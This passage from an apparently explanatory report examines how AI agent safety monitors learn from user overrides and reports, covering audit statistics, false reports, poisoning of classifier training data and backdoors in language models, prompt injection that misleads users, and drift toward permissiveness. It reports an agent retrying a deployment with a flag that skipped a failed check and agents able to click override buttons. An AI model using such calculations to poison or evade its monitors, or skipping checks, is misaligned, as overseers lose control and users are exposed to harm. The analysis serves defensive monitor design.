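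Agents differ from the apple and bail examples because allowing an action may reveal harm late or never, whereas tasting an apple settles whether it was good. Blocking an action reveals only the user's opinion of the block, not what the action would have done. Most labels therefore come from blocked actions and record what somebody thought rather than what happened. Payment companies let some suspect payments through to learn their outcome, but an operator can hardly let an agent delete a production database for the same purpose. One difference helps the operator, because an expert can inspect an allowed action in the log afterwards without delaying anyone.

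### Who supplies the labels

Some users are far more likely than others to supply a label, even for the same kind of mistake. Tang and colleagues drew their sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and made their logs public. They warn that this sample favours early adopters and leaves out much private and company work. Long sessions also contribute far more reactions than short ones. The median command-line session had five user messages, while the busiest 5% had at least 59. If an operator gives every reaction equal weight, the monitor will learn disproportionately from heavy users.

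Users also complain about some failures more readily than others. Tang and colleagues expect their data to be more complete for ignored instructions and overreach than for small coding errors, which developers often fix without comment. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Serious damage may be that rare, but these logs can't show damage that nobody mentioned.

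Users can complain often and still miss hidden problems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions and found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Objections alone followed about 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the code the agent had written. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, against 0.12 when people had written it all. A vulnerability in code differs from a dangerous action, but it resembles one that a monitor misses in that nothing visibly breaks.

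Some of the most annoyed users probably supply no overrides because they have turned the checks off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Even with auto mode on, most sessions may contain no denials. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included one.

Missing sessions can change an estimate considerably. Baumann and colleagues give their sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, but calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned unrecorded and would have scored zero.

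Privacy choices narrow the sample further. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions for serious harm that users had not explicitly asked for. It included only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Customers with the most sensitive code are presumably the least likely to agree. Anthropic found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Because of how the sessions were selected, these percentages don't show how common such harm is overall or how much the safety system missed. If the system detects harm more easily in one mode, the comparison between modes could also be misleading.

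### What employees caught at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions has the same limitation, because it includes only actions that an employee denied or somebody later flagged. Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

The 17% miss rate is therefore the rate among dangerous actions that somebody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same things, the classifier misses a larger share of the actions nobody noticed. For example, if people notice half of all overeager actions and the classifier misses 40% of the other half, its overall miss rate is 28.5%. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the classifier's first stage, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

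Collecting similar cases may now be harder. Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default, so most actions that the classifier allows run without a prompt. An employee can still flag a wrongly allowed action afterwards but can't deny it beforehand. Unless Anthropic looks for these misses in some other way, new cases will probably over-represent actions that the classifier already blocks.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reads OpenAI employees' coding sessions after they end. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them prompted by deliberate internal tests. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported and found further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

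Those further incidents are good evidence that employees' reports are incomplete, but the perfect score on reported cases is weaker evidence that the monitor rarely misses incidents. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports. If there were 20, a monitor that misses 10% of such cases would still have about a 12% chance of catching them all. Employees are also likely to notice the cases that are easier to spot, and an incident that both they and the monitor missed would not appear in the comparison.

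OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor also leaves out less than 0.1% of that traffic. That could still be nearly 10,000 sessions in every ten million, and they aren't a random sample because they come mostly from custom or local setups.

### Random audits

An operator can look for unreported misses by having an expert judge a random sample of allowed actions, much as email providers have asked volunteers to label random messages. The main difficulty is that misses are rare. A uniform audit of 1,000 of the 994,105 allowed actions finds 0.1 misses on average, so about nine audits in ten find none.

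Finding no misses in a random sample doesn't rule out a high miss rate either. If 1,000 randomly chosen allowed actions contain no misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of misses is about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 of the allowed actions. Since the monitor caught 900 dangerous actions, 3,000 misses would mean it missed 77% of all dangerous actions.

An audit is more efficient if it concentrates on the actions that the monitor came closest to blocking. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 allowed actions with the highest danger scores. Auditing a random 1,000 of those finds about 8 misses. Since the audit covers a tenth of the group, the operator multiplies by 10 and estimates that the group contains 80. The number found will usually vary by chance between about 3 and 13, which gives estimates from 30 to 130. A uniform audit would have to cover about 79,500 actions to find 8 misses.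 At five minutes per action, that would take more than 6,600 hours, compared with 83 for the concentrated audit.

This method is called inverse probability weighting. If πᵢ is the probability that the audit selects action i, then

estimated number of misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found

The audit selects each miss with probability πᵢ. A miss adds 1/πᵢ to the total if selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average if the operator knows every probability, none of them is zero and the expert judges correctly. The operator can apply the same weights in training, so that an audited action, safe or dangerous, counts as 10 examples if its probability of selection was 1 in 10.

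User reports have selection probabilities too, but nobody knows what they are, whereas in an audit the operator sets them. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls the chance that a true positive gets labelled its propensity score. It gives the example of sick people, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. If the operator knew that users report 2% of all misses, the two reports in the running example would stand for 100 misses. But the rate is surely much lower for a leak that is hard to notice than for a deleted folder.

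The assumption that 80% of the misses lie in the top 1% of allowed actions may be optimistic. The published rates for auto mode's two stages allow a rough check. After the first stage flags actions, the second stage releases some of them, amounting to about 8% of all safe actions and 10.4% of all overeager ones. These released overeager actions make up about 61% of the overeager actions that auto mode misses.

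An audit of only the released actions would therefore find misses about 7.5 times as often as a uniform audit. If misses were that concentrated in the running example, auditing 1,000 actions would find 0.75 misses on average, not 8. This estimate rests on only 52 overeager actions, but it suggests that an operator would need a finer score to choose which released actions to audit.

### Misses that look safe

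The other 20 misses in the running example are scattered among 984,105 actions that the monitor scored as plainly safe. If the operator never audits those actions, they will estimate about 80 misses instead of 100, and nothing in the audit will reveal the undercount.

Auditing another 1,000 actions from this group hardly helps. Each audited action represents about 984 actions, and the audit has a 2% chance of finding a miss. The estimated number of misses usually stays near 80 because the audit finds nothing, but it jumps to more than 1,000 if the audit finds a miss. The average over many audits would be right, but any single estimate would be far off.

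A second monitor can help if it works differently from the first. One that reviews the whole session afterwards, as OpenAI's internal monitor does, also receives the command output that auto mode's classifier lacks, so it might give a high risk score to an action that the classifier scored as harmless. The operator could then audit the actions that the second monitor ranks as riskiest. This won't uncover harmful actions that both monitors score as safe.

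To cover harms that nobody notices, the operator needs synthetic dangerous cases, whose writers already know the label. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

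Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so Anthropic warns that the 7% figure is not the miss rate on real traffic. Weighting can't convert it into that rate, because the synthetic attacks were not sampled from real traffic and so have no selection probabilities. They can show that a monitor misses a particular kind of action, but not how often agents attempt it.

A test also needs safe examples, and a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a session was safe. Baumann and colleagues report that SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of attacks designed to evade agent monitors, uses SWE-chat sessions as its harmless baseline. They also report that a team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. An operator who used such sessions without checking them could count a correct block as a false positive.

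## Deliberately false reports from insiders, outsiders and injected content

The false labels discussed so far come from haste, misunderstanding and gaps in what users notice. But once a monitor learns from overrides and reports, some people have a reason to submit false ones, because a false report can loosen a control for everyone. The operator therefore has to ask who could have produced each label and what they stood to gain.

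### Who can falsify a label

The most likely source of deliberately false reports may be an ordinary employee with a deadline. A developer whose deployments keep getting blocked can report every block as a mistake, knowing that the monitor applied its rule correctly. These reports come from a genuine login and look like everyone else's, and the developer may not think of them as an attack.

Outsiders can open their own accounts to submit false reports. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied how coding assistants use feedback and concluded that anyone with an account, including someone running bots, could feed a system false reactions. The components it lists as learning from users' reactions include filters that block insecure code suggestions, which are similar to an agent monitor. It also examined existing defences and found them ineffective. Email providers have faced the same tactic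 in campaigns of false "not spam" reports. An outsider who steals an account also gains whatever trust its owner has built up.

An agent that can control the screen or edit settings files may itself be able to override the monitor, and it could do so without any hidden aim. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. If such an agent could use the override button, it would produce "safe" labels for its own blocked actions.

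A user can also be honest but misinformed. For example, injected content on a web page might describe an upload as a routine licence check, and the agent might repeat this to the user. A user who believed it would override the block and report a false positive, much as bank customers coached by fraudsters confirm payments. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that injected content can also corrupt a safety classifier's retraining data without a user's help, at a contamination rate of about 1%.

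### False "safe" and false "dangerous" labels

A false "safe" label pushes the monitor to allow something it should block. Thousands of such labels spread over every kind of action would do broad damage, but the operator would probably notice because the miss rate would rise on almost any test. Someone who wants to get past one control can instead file every false report about the type of action it blocks, which would leave the monitor's overall performance almost unchanged.

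False "dangerous" labels can also loosen a monitor indirectly, by teaching it to block safe actions. In the running example, 900 of the 5,895 blocks are correct. If false missed-harm reports doubled the number of wrong blocks to 9,990, only 8% of blocks would be correct, and users would demand fewer blocks. The quickest fix is to raise the blocking threshold, which would also let through some of the 900 actions that were correctly blocked. Huang and colleagues likewise say that too many false alarms from a safety classifier may force the defender to accept more misses. An operator who checks only for false "safe" labels would not find the cause.

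A campaign of false "dangerous" labels can also have a narrow target, such as a competitor's service that the attacker wants the monitor to block. Huang and colleagues expect that the narrower the target, the less likely the provider is to notice.

### Twelve false reports out of 15,000

Suppose an operator receives 15,000 reports a month, of which 20 concern one rare type of action, such as changing who can read the company's backups. If 12 of those 20 are false, they make up only 0.08% of all reports but 60% of the evidence about that action.

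Suppose also that six of the eight honest reports are labeled "dangerous" and two are labeled "safe". The false reports raise the share of "safe" labels from 25% to 70%. Five false reports would have been enough for a "safe" majority.

The usual quality checks would probably miss this. A random sample of 500 of the 15,000 reports has about a two in three chance of containing none of the 12. Testing the updated monitor may not reveal the problem either. If two of 1,000 dangerous test actions are of this type and the monitor starts to allow both, its miss rate rises from, say, 10% to 10.2%. The operator has to count reports and measure errors separately for each type of action, and some types will have too few reports or errors to judge.

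Recommender systems have the same weakness. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that fake profiles could raise the exposure of a chosen item even when they made up only 0.05% of all profiles, although the tests did not include the fraud detection a real platform would run.

### How many false examples it takes

Research on language models also suggests that false data can do harm even when it is a small share of the total. The best-known result comes from a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. The documents were designed to install a backdoor, which would make the model produce gibberish only when the input contained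 a particular trigger. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents.

An operator who updates a monitor is more likely to fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

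The false data in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) were closer to user reports, because they consisted of the up and down votes that any user can give. In a test with false financial news, about 100 poisoned votes had a statistically significant effect. Even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, they raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer in multiple-choice questions from 34% to 73%. The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For invented facts, it gave the false answer in only 16% of cases, even when half of 10,000 examples were false. But after training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them false, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it something new. If so, false votes could be effective against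 monitors, which can already answer "safe". The experiments used small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that these lacked.

Adding clean data can make false examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 digits with both a white patch and a false label. The classifier almost always misread patched digits of the same kinds, but misread only 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the first kinds, without the patch, the 9.8% rose to 60.5%. They attribute the rise to the classifier learning from the clean examples that the false label goes with the patch, not the digit. Unrelated clean examples did not have this effect. Honest reports about similar actions might likewise strengthen a false exception in a monitor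 when the operator expects them to weaken it.

None of these studies tested an agent monitor trained on overrides, and there are reasons to expect different results for one. Souly and colleagues studied narrow behaviours, found that further clean training slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and did not test whether backdoors survive the later stages of training a real model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did test this for agents. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor still fired at least once in 32 attempts on about 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and below, it fired on at most 1.4%. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to create a general backdoor.

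A backdoor's trigger also hardly ever appears in clean data, so almost nothing contradicts the poisoned examples. A false report may lack this advantage. When someone falsely reports that a common action is safe, many honest labels for the same action contradict the report, so the share of false labels probably still matters. A rare action has few honest labels, which makes the situation closer to a backdoor. In both cases, clean data seems to protect a monitor only if it covers the same kind of case.

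In one of their main experiments, Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 examples for one language model and a few thousand for another, so the number 250 does not carry over. If the monitor consults stored cases, a false report may take effect without any training. Sun and colleagues manipulated both a coding assistant that looked up examples from past user feedback and one that kept training on it.

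### Labels that an agent cannot produce

An operator can accept only labels that come from an authenticated user's action, made through a control the agent cannot reach. Codex and Claude Code already handle permissions in roughly this way. In Codex, OpenAI's software creates the marker that shows a user's approval, so a web page does not create one by claiming that the user has approved. The marker also has higher standing than ordinary conversation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users cannot change Claude's permission mode by asking it in chat, and settings stored in a project's repository cannot turn on auto mode or turn off permission checks.

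Claude Code's classifier also ignores auto mode rules stored in the repository because, as Anthropic explains, a repository or build step could otherwise add its own exceptions. But the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, so anyone who can change that file still has some influence over the classifier.

A login alone does not prove that a person acted. OpenAI warns that when Codex uses a browser in which the user is signed in, websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's own. If the operator collects false positive reports through an ordinary web form, the agent could fill it in. The form needs protection similar to the limits OpenAI places on Codex. OpenAI stops Codex from approving security prompts on the computer, and from automating terminal apps or Codex itself, because that automation could bypass its security policies.

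Messages from a "user" may not come from a person either. Agents can hand part of a task to a subagent, where the main agent's instruction appears as the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that the agent made the choice. An operator who collects labels from subagent transcripts would have to trace each approval back to a person.

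These checks keep out labels that an agent fabricates. They don't stop false labels from insiders, colluding users or users misled by injected content, because in each case a real user clicked the button. Someone with a stolen login also passes, unless the operator asks for a second proof of identity.

### Hiding the agent's words from the monitor

Claude Code hides the results of commands from its classifier, so injected content in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also hides the agent's own prose, so the agent can't argue that an action is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic found that showing the classifier both made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to judge.

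The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of the context. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

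Codex makes the opposite tradeoff. Its reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. This doesn't show which design is better, because nearly all of the difference comes from the agents. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, so a reviewer that reads tool results can still stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the results.

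Users still see text that is hidden from the monitor, and they may approve something because of what the agent said. Training is also exposed, because an expert deciding whether a reported block was a mistake often needs the tool results that the classifier never saw, and those may contain the injected content. If another model does the labelling, the operator has to protect that model from it too.

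### Separating the person who benefits from the person who labels

A developer who wants an action allowed shouldn't decide whether it was safe. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified cases, so that the rules don't incorporate every observation from real use. An analyst has less reason than the person who reported the block to call it a mistake, but a reviewing developer may have just as much, particularly if they work on the same product.

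Analysts have their own interests, since a security team usually takes the blame for a missed attack but seldom for a wrong block. Separating them from the people who file reports adds little protection if they judge a case only on the reporter's account. In a small company, the people who write the code may also administer the monitor. Separation is still one of the few measures that work against an insider acting alone, because the insider has to persuade a second person.

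### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

An operator can give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. If a reporter is right with probability a, whether the action is safe or dangerous, and reporters err independently, the best weight is

w = ln(a / (1 − a))

Each report multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by a/(1 − a), where a is the probability that the reporter is right, and taking logarithms turns those multiplications into a sum. A reporter who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so one report from the first outweighs seven from the second. A reporter who does no better than chance has a weight of zero.

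Collusion breaks the assumption that reports are independent. Twelve accounts that are each 60% accurate have a combined weight of 4.87, enough to outvote the reliable reporter. If one person controls all 12, their combined weight should be 0.41, the same as a single account.

A person's accuracy also depends on the kind of case. The intensive care doctors who called alerts inaccurate were mostly right about allergies but always wrong about drug interactions, so a single score would have greatly overrated them on interactions. An insider could exploit a single score by reporting genuine mistakes for months and then submitting one false report on a case that matters. The operator must also score people against an independent judgement of each case. If it scores them by how often they agree with the majority, a large enough group of colluding accounts will look reliable.

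One objection to reputation weights is that they favour established insiders, who are well placed to abuse them. A common cautious estimate of accuracy is (correct reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2). A newcomer with no record gets an estimate of 50% and a weight of zero, while someone with 95 correct reports out of 100 gets a weight of 2.77. Six newcomers who truthfully call an action dangerous would be outvoted by one such insider who calls it safe.

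The objection is right if reputation weights decide the label, but they do less harm if they only decide which cases an expert reviews first. The operator can also limit how much weight anyone can accumulate, and review a random share of newcomers' reports so that they have a chance to build a record. Reports of missed harm should probably be reviewed whoever sends them, since a new user may be the only one to have seen the damage. People could then flood the reviewers with false alarms, but limits on volume would deal with that better than reputation weights.

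### Capping influence

Caps on how many reports can count from one person or organisation have to apply within each type of action. A cap of 1% of all reports would let one organisation supply 150 of the 15,000, but five were enough to change the verdict on backup access.

Suppose the operator counts at most three reports per organisation on each type of action. If all 12 false reports come from one organisation, the count is five "safe" to six "dangerous" and the block stays in place. Two colluding organisations can supply six counted reports, which makes the count eight to six and lifts the block. With a cap of one report, lifting it takes five organisations. In general, if honest reporters favour "dangerous" by d reports and the cap is k, the false reporters need more than d/k organisations. The protection a cap gives therefore depends on how much it costs to create an organisation that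 the operator accepts as real, and free accounts cost almost nothing.

Caps also discard honest reports. A company with unusual infrastructure may have the same action wrongly blocked 40 times, yet only one of its reports would count. The operator can fix that company's settings without changing the monitor for everyone. For very rare actions, reports don't provide enough evidence under any cap, so the operator could require an expert to decide on any change, however many reports arrive.

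### Holding back sudden bursts

The rare action in the example normally draws eight reports a month. If reports arrive independently, 20 or more would arrive by chance in about one month in 4,000. An operator tracking 200 types of action would therefore see such a month by chance roughly once every 20 months, which is rare enough that the operator could hold back the reports and investigate each time.

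A smaller campaign can avoid triggering that alarm. If the operator trains on each month's reports separately, five false ones are enough to give "safe" reports a majority. They would bring an average month's total to 13, and honest reporting alone produces at least that many in about one month in 16. Training on a year of reports together makes the attack harder. With 72 honest "dangerous" reports and 24 honest "safe" ones, the campaign would need 49 false reports. Spread evenly, these would hardly stand out in any one month, but they would raise the yearly total from an expected 96 to 145, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

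Real mistakes cause bursts of reports too. When a new release starts to block something harmless, many users report it within days, and a quarantine delays the correction just when they need it. Real reports also cluster more than this calculation assumes, so the operator will get false alarms more often than once every 20 months.

Automatic filters can't reliably separate the false reports in quarantine from the genuine ones. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tested a filter for poisoned training data, states that its rules can miss small poisoned sets or remove a lot of clean data along with larger ones. In one test where half the data was poisoned, a comparison filter that knew the exact share and removed half the data caught only 50.8% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random removal would catch. Training a trial monitor on the quarantined reports alone could also mislead the operator,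 because Clarke and colleagues found that some false examples have little effect until they are mixed with clean ones. The trial therefore has to include the ordinary training data, and the operator has to test the updated monitor on the specific type of action the reports concern.

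## How learning from overrides makes a monitor more permissive over time

A monitor can become too permissive even if nobody files a false report on purpose. Suppose it blocks an agent's upload to a file-sharing service and the user overrides the block. The operator's software labels the upload "safe", and the next version of the monitor gives similar uploads a lower danger score. Some of them now go through unblocked, so users have nothing to override and the operator gets no more labels for them. The monitor still blocks uploads with higher scores, but if users override most of those blocks too, the scores fall again.

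### Why wrong permissions outlast wrong blocks

Suppose the monitor blocks one type of action 100 times a week, and five of the 100 are dangerous. If users override 95% of wrong blocks and 60% of correct ones, as in the running example, the operator receives about 93 overrides a week. After four weeks, the operator has 373 "safe" labels and 27 "dangerous" ones, and decides to allow the action.

Five harmful actions a week now go through. If users report 2% of them, the operator receives one missed-harm report every ten weeks on average, and has a 14% chance of receiving none for 20 weeks. If each report counted the same as an override, canceling out the labels from those first four weeks would take 66 years of reports.

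Wrongly blocking a harmless action doesn't last nearly as long as wrongly allowing a harmful one. When an update starts to cause such blocks, users override them the same day and keep doing so until the operator fixes the problem.

This difference is enough to cause drift even when updates are equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose each monthly update wrongly blocks two types of action and wrongly allows two others. The operator fixes each wrong block within a month, but withdraws a wrong permission only after three missed-harm reports, which take about 30 weeks to arrive. Eventually, the monitor will be wrongly blocking about two types of action and wrongly allowing about 14.

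The 2% reporting rate is an assumption, and drift is probably worst for harms that users seldom notice, such as leaks.

### A rule that holds the override rate steady

An operator can cause the same drift without retraining anything, just by adjusting the threshold, which is the danger score above which the monitor blocks. The simplest rule is

threshold(t+1) = threshold(t) + g·(override(t) − a)

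Here override(t) is 1 if the monitor blocks action t and the user overrides the block, and 0 otherwise. The target a is the number of overrides per action that the operator is willing to accept, and g sets the step size. Each override raises the threshold, so the monitor blocks less. Every other action lowers it slightly.

Adding up the first T steps gives

threshold(T+1) − threshold(1) = g·(number of overrides − a·T)

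Dividing both sides by g·T gives

override rate − a = [threshold(T+1) − threshold(1)] / (g·T)

The threshold can't drift far outside the range of possible scores. If it rises above the highest score, the monitor blocks nothing, the overrides stop and the threshold comes back down. If it falls below the lowest score, the monitor blocks everything and users' overrides push it back up. The top of the fraction therefore stays small while the bottom keeps growing, so the override rate settles at a, regardless of how dangerous the actions are.

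Gibbs and Candès (2021) prove this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for a rule of the same kind that adjusts the width of a forecast's range. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) writes the rule in the form used here. With scores from 0 to 1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the override rate would be within about 0.02 percentage points of the target after a million actions.

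Gibbs and Candès designed a rule to predict ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. On stock market data, it stayed close to that target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, when a method with fixed settings failed. But each range could be checked afterwards against what the market did. An override shows only that a user wanted to go ahead, so the same mathematics guarantees that a monitor will annoy users at a steady rate, but not that it will be safe.

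Users in the running example make 5,285 overrides per million actions. If the operator sets the target at 1,000, the threshold will rise until about four fifths of those overrides are gone, regardless of the effect on the miss rate. If attackers then discover the service, dangerous actions might rise from 1,000 to 10,000 per million. Since users override 60% of correct blocks, about 1,667 correct blocks would be enough to reach the target. The rule therefore loosens the monitor because the danger has increased, and even a monitor that never blocked a safe action would have to let through 83% of the dangerous ones.

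Setting the target as a share of blocks would be worse. If users override 60% of correct blocks, no threshold could meet a target of 10%. The threshold would rise until the monitor blocked nothing, and the monitor would then have no blocks from which to learn that the threshold was too high.

Google has used a 10% limit on complaints about its code checkers, apparently with good results. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) explains that developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If "Not useful" clicks pass 10%, the team disables the checker until its authors improve it. Each "Not useful" click also files a bug report with the checker's owners. One checker drew about one complaint a week from developers who thought it had miscounted, but it was right every time. Its owners reworded the warning and the complaints stopped. A rule that only counted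 clicks would have counted those complaints against a correct checker.

### How much a missed-harm report has to count

The operator can add missed-harm reports to the rule, so that each one lowers the threshold:

threshold(t+1) = threshold(t) + g·(override(t) − a − w·report(t))

The same sum shows that the override rate now settles at a plus w times the report rate. The operator therefore tolerates more overrides when there are more reports of harm, as it should.

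The problem is that w has to be very large. The running example has two missed-harm reports per million actions. With 5,285 overrides and a target of 1,000, each report has to count as much as about 2,140 overrides to keep the threshold where it is. At a step size of 0.005, a single report would then move the threshold by more than ten times the entire range of scores, and the monitor would block everything until users had made some 2,000 overrides. The operator could avoid these jumps by making the steps about 1,000 times smaller, but the threshold would then take about 1,000 times as long to adjust.

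The weight also depends on the share of misses that users report, which the operator doesn't know. If users report one miss in 1,000 instead of one in 50, w has to be about 43,000. No weight can correct for harm that nobody notices. And when one report outweighs thousands of overrides, people have a strong incentive to file false reports.

### Drift in users' own settings

Public evidence doesn't show whether any deployed agent monitor has drifted in this way, but there is good evidence that users loosen their own settings. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. If both percentages refer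 to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had one with practically no limits.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Because that figure counts anyone who has ever done so, it rises over time even if people don't become more careless. Most of these choices were presumably reactions to routine permission prompts, since auto mode became the default only in August.

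OpenAI similarly found that many of its own staff allowed every "python" command. Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

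That is plausible, and some of the extra trust was probably deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The comparison between new and experienced users is less clear, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Interruptions are also a poor substitute for missed-harm reports. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of five reasons doesn't include stopping the agent from doing something dangerous, though some of the corrections may have been about that.

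### What happens if a monitor never adapts

A monitor that keeps making the same mistakes also becomes less safe, because people stop using it. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because fatigue from permission requests was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether. Google dropped FindBugs, an earlier code checker, from its review tool in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose trust in FindBugs.

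People who can't turn warnings off may stop reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that overriding medication alerts can become a habit that makes doctors overlook the correct ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found signs of this. Very few alerts were right overall, but among the cases where doctors responded wrongly, right alerts outnumbered wrong ones by almost two to one.

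Suppose a strict monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and users bypass it in 25% of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, 32.5% of them go through. A looser monitor that misses 20%, but that users bypass in only 5% of sessions, lets through 24%. The looser monitor is safer, provided that loosening it reduces bypassing.

This is a strong argument for reducing wrong blocks, but not necessarily for learning from overrides to do it. The operator can also make each wrong block less disruptive. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually finds another route by itself, so a false positive typically leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. Users have less reason to switch off a monitor that rarely stops their work.

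### Blocks that no override can relax

The most direct way to limit drift is to exclude some kinds of action from the learning loop, so that their threshold stays fixed however many users object. Claude Code's "hard deny" rules already work like this within a session, as do its checks on commands that would delete a home directory or an entire disk. No allow rule can approve a deletion that these checks detect. In auto mode, the terminal prompts the user about the deletion and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

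Such a category has to be narrow, because the operator has given up the usual way of finding its mistakes. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode has only one built-in hard deny rule, against sending data to outsiders. Users also push to loosen fixed limits. They can replace the built-in rule with their own list, unless their organisation has set it centrally. A recent version of Claude Code also has a setting that turns off the deletion prompt for people who bypass permissions, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines that hold nothing they need to keep.

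### Stricter evidence for loosening than for tightening

Within a conversation, Claude Code requires less evidence to block an action than to allow one. If a user says "don't push", the classifier immediately blocks pushes, even those it would normally allow, and only the user can lift the restriction. An approval has to be specific and normally covers only one action. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, the restriction can disappear along with the message that stated it.

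An operator can apply the same principle to updates. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, the monitor should block any action with more than about a 1% chance (exactly 1/101) of being dangerous. It should therefore keep blocking the action in the worked example, even though 95 of every 100 blocks are wrong.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these actions are dangerous, the operator needs an independent reviewer to examine about 300 randomly chosen blocks and find no danger in any of them. A sample of 20 would be far too small, since it would contain no dangerous action 36% of the time. One confirmed case of harm could be enough to restore the block until somebody investigates.

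This can also make a monitor more restrictive over time. If an action is dangerous once in 10,000 times and agents perform it constantly, someone will eventually confirm that it caused harm, and a permanent block would then be a mistake. The restored block therefore needs a review deadline, or users will end up with the kind of monitor they switch off.

### Exceptions that expire

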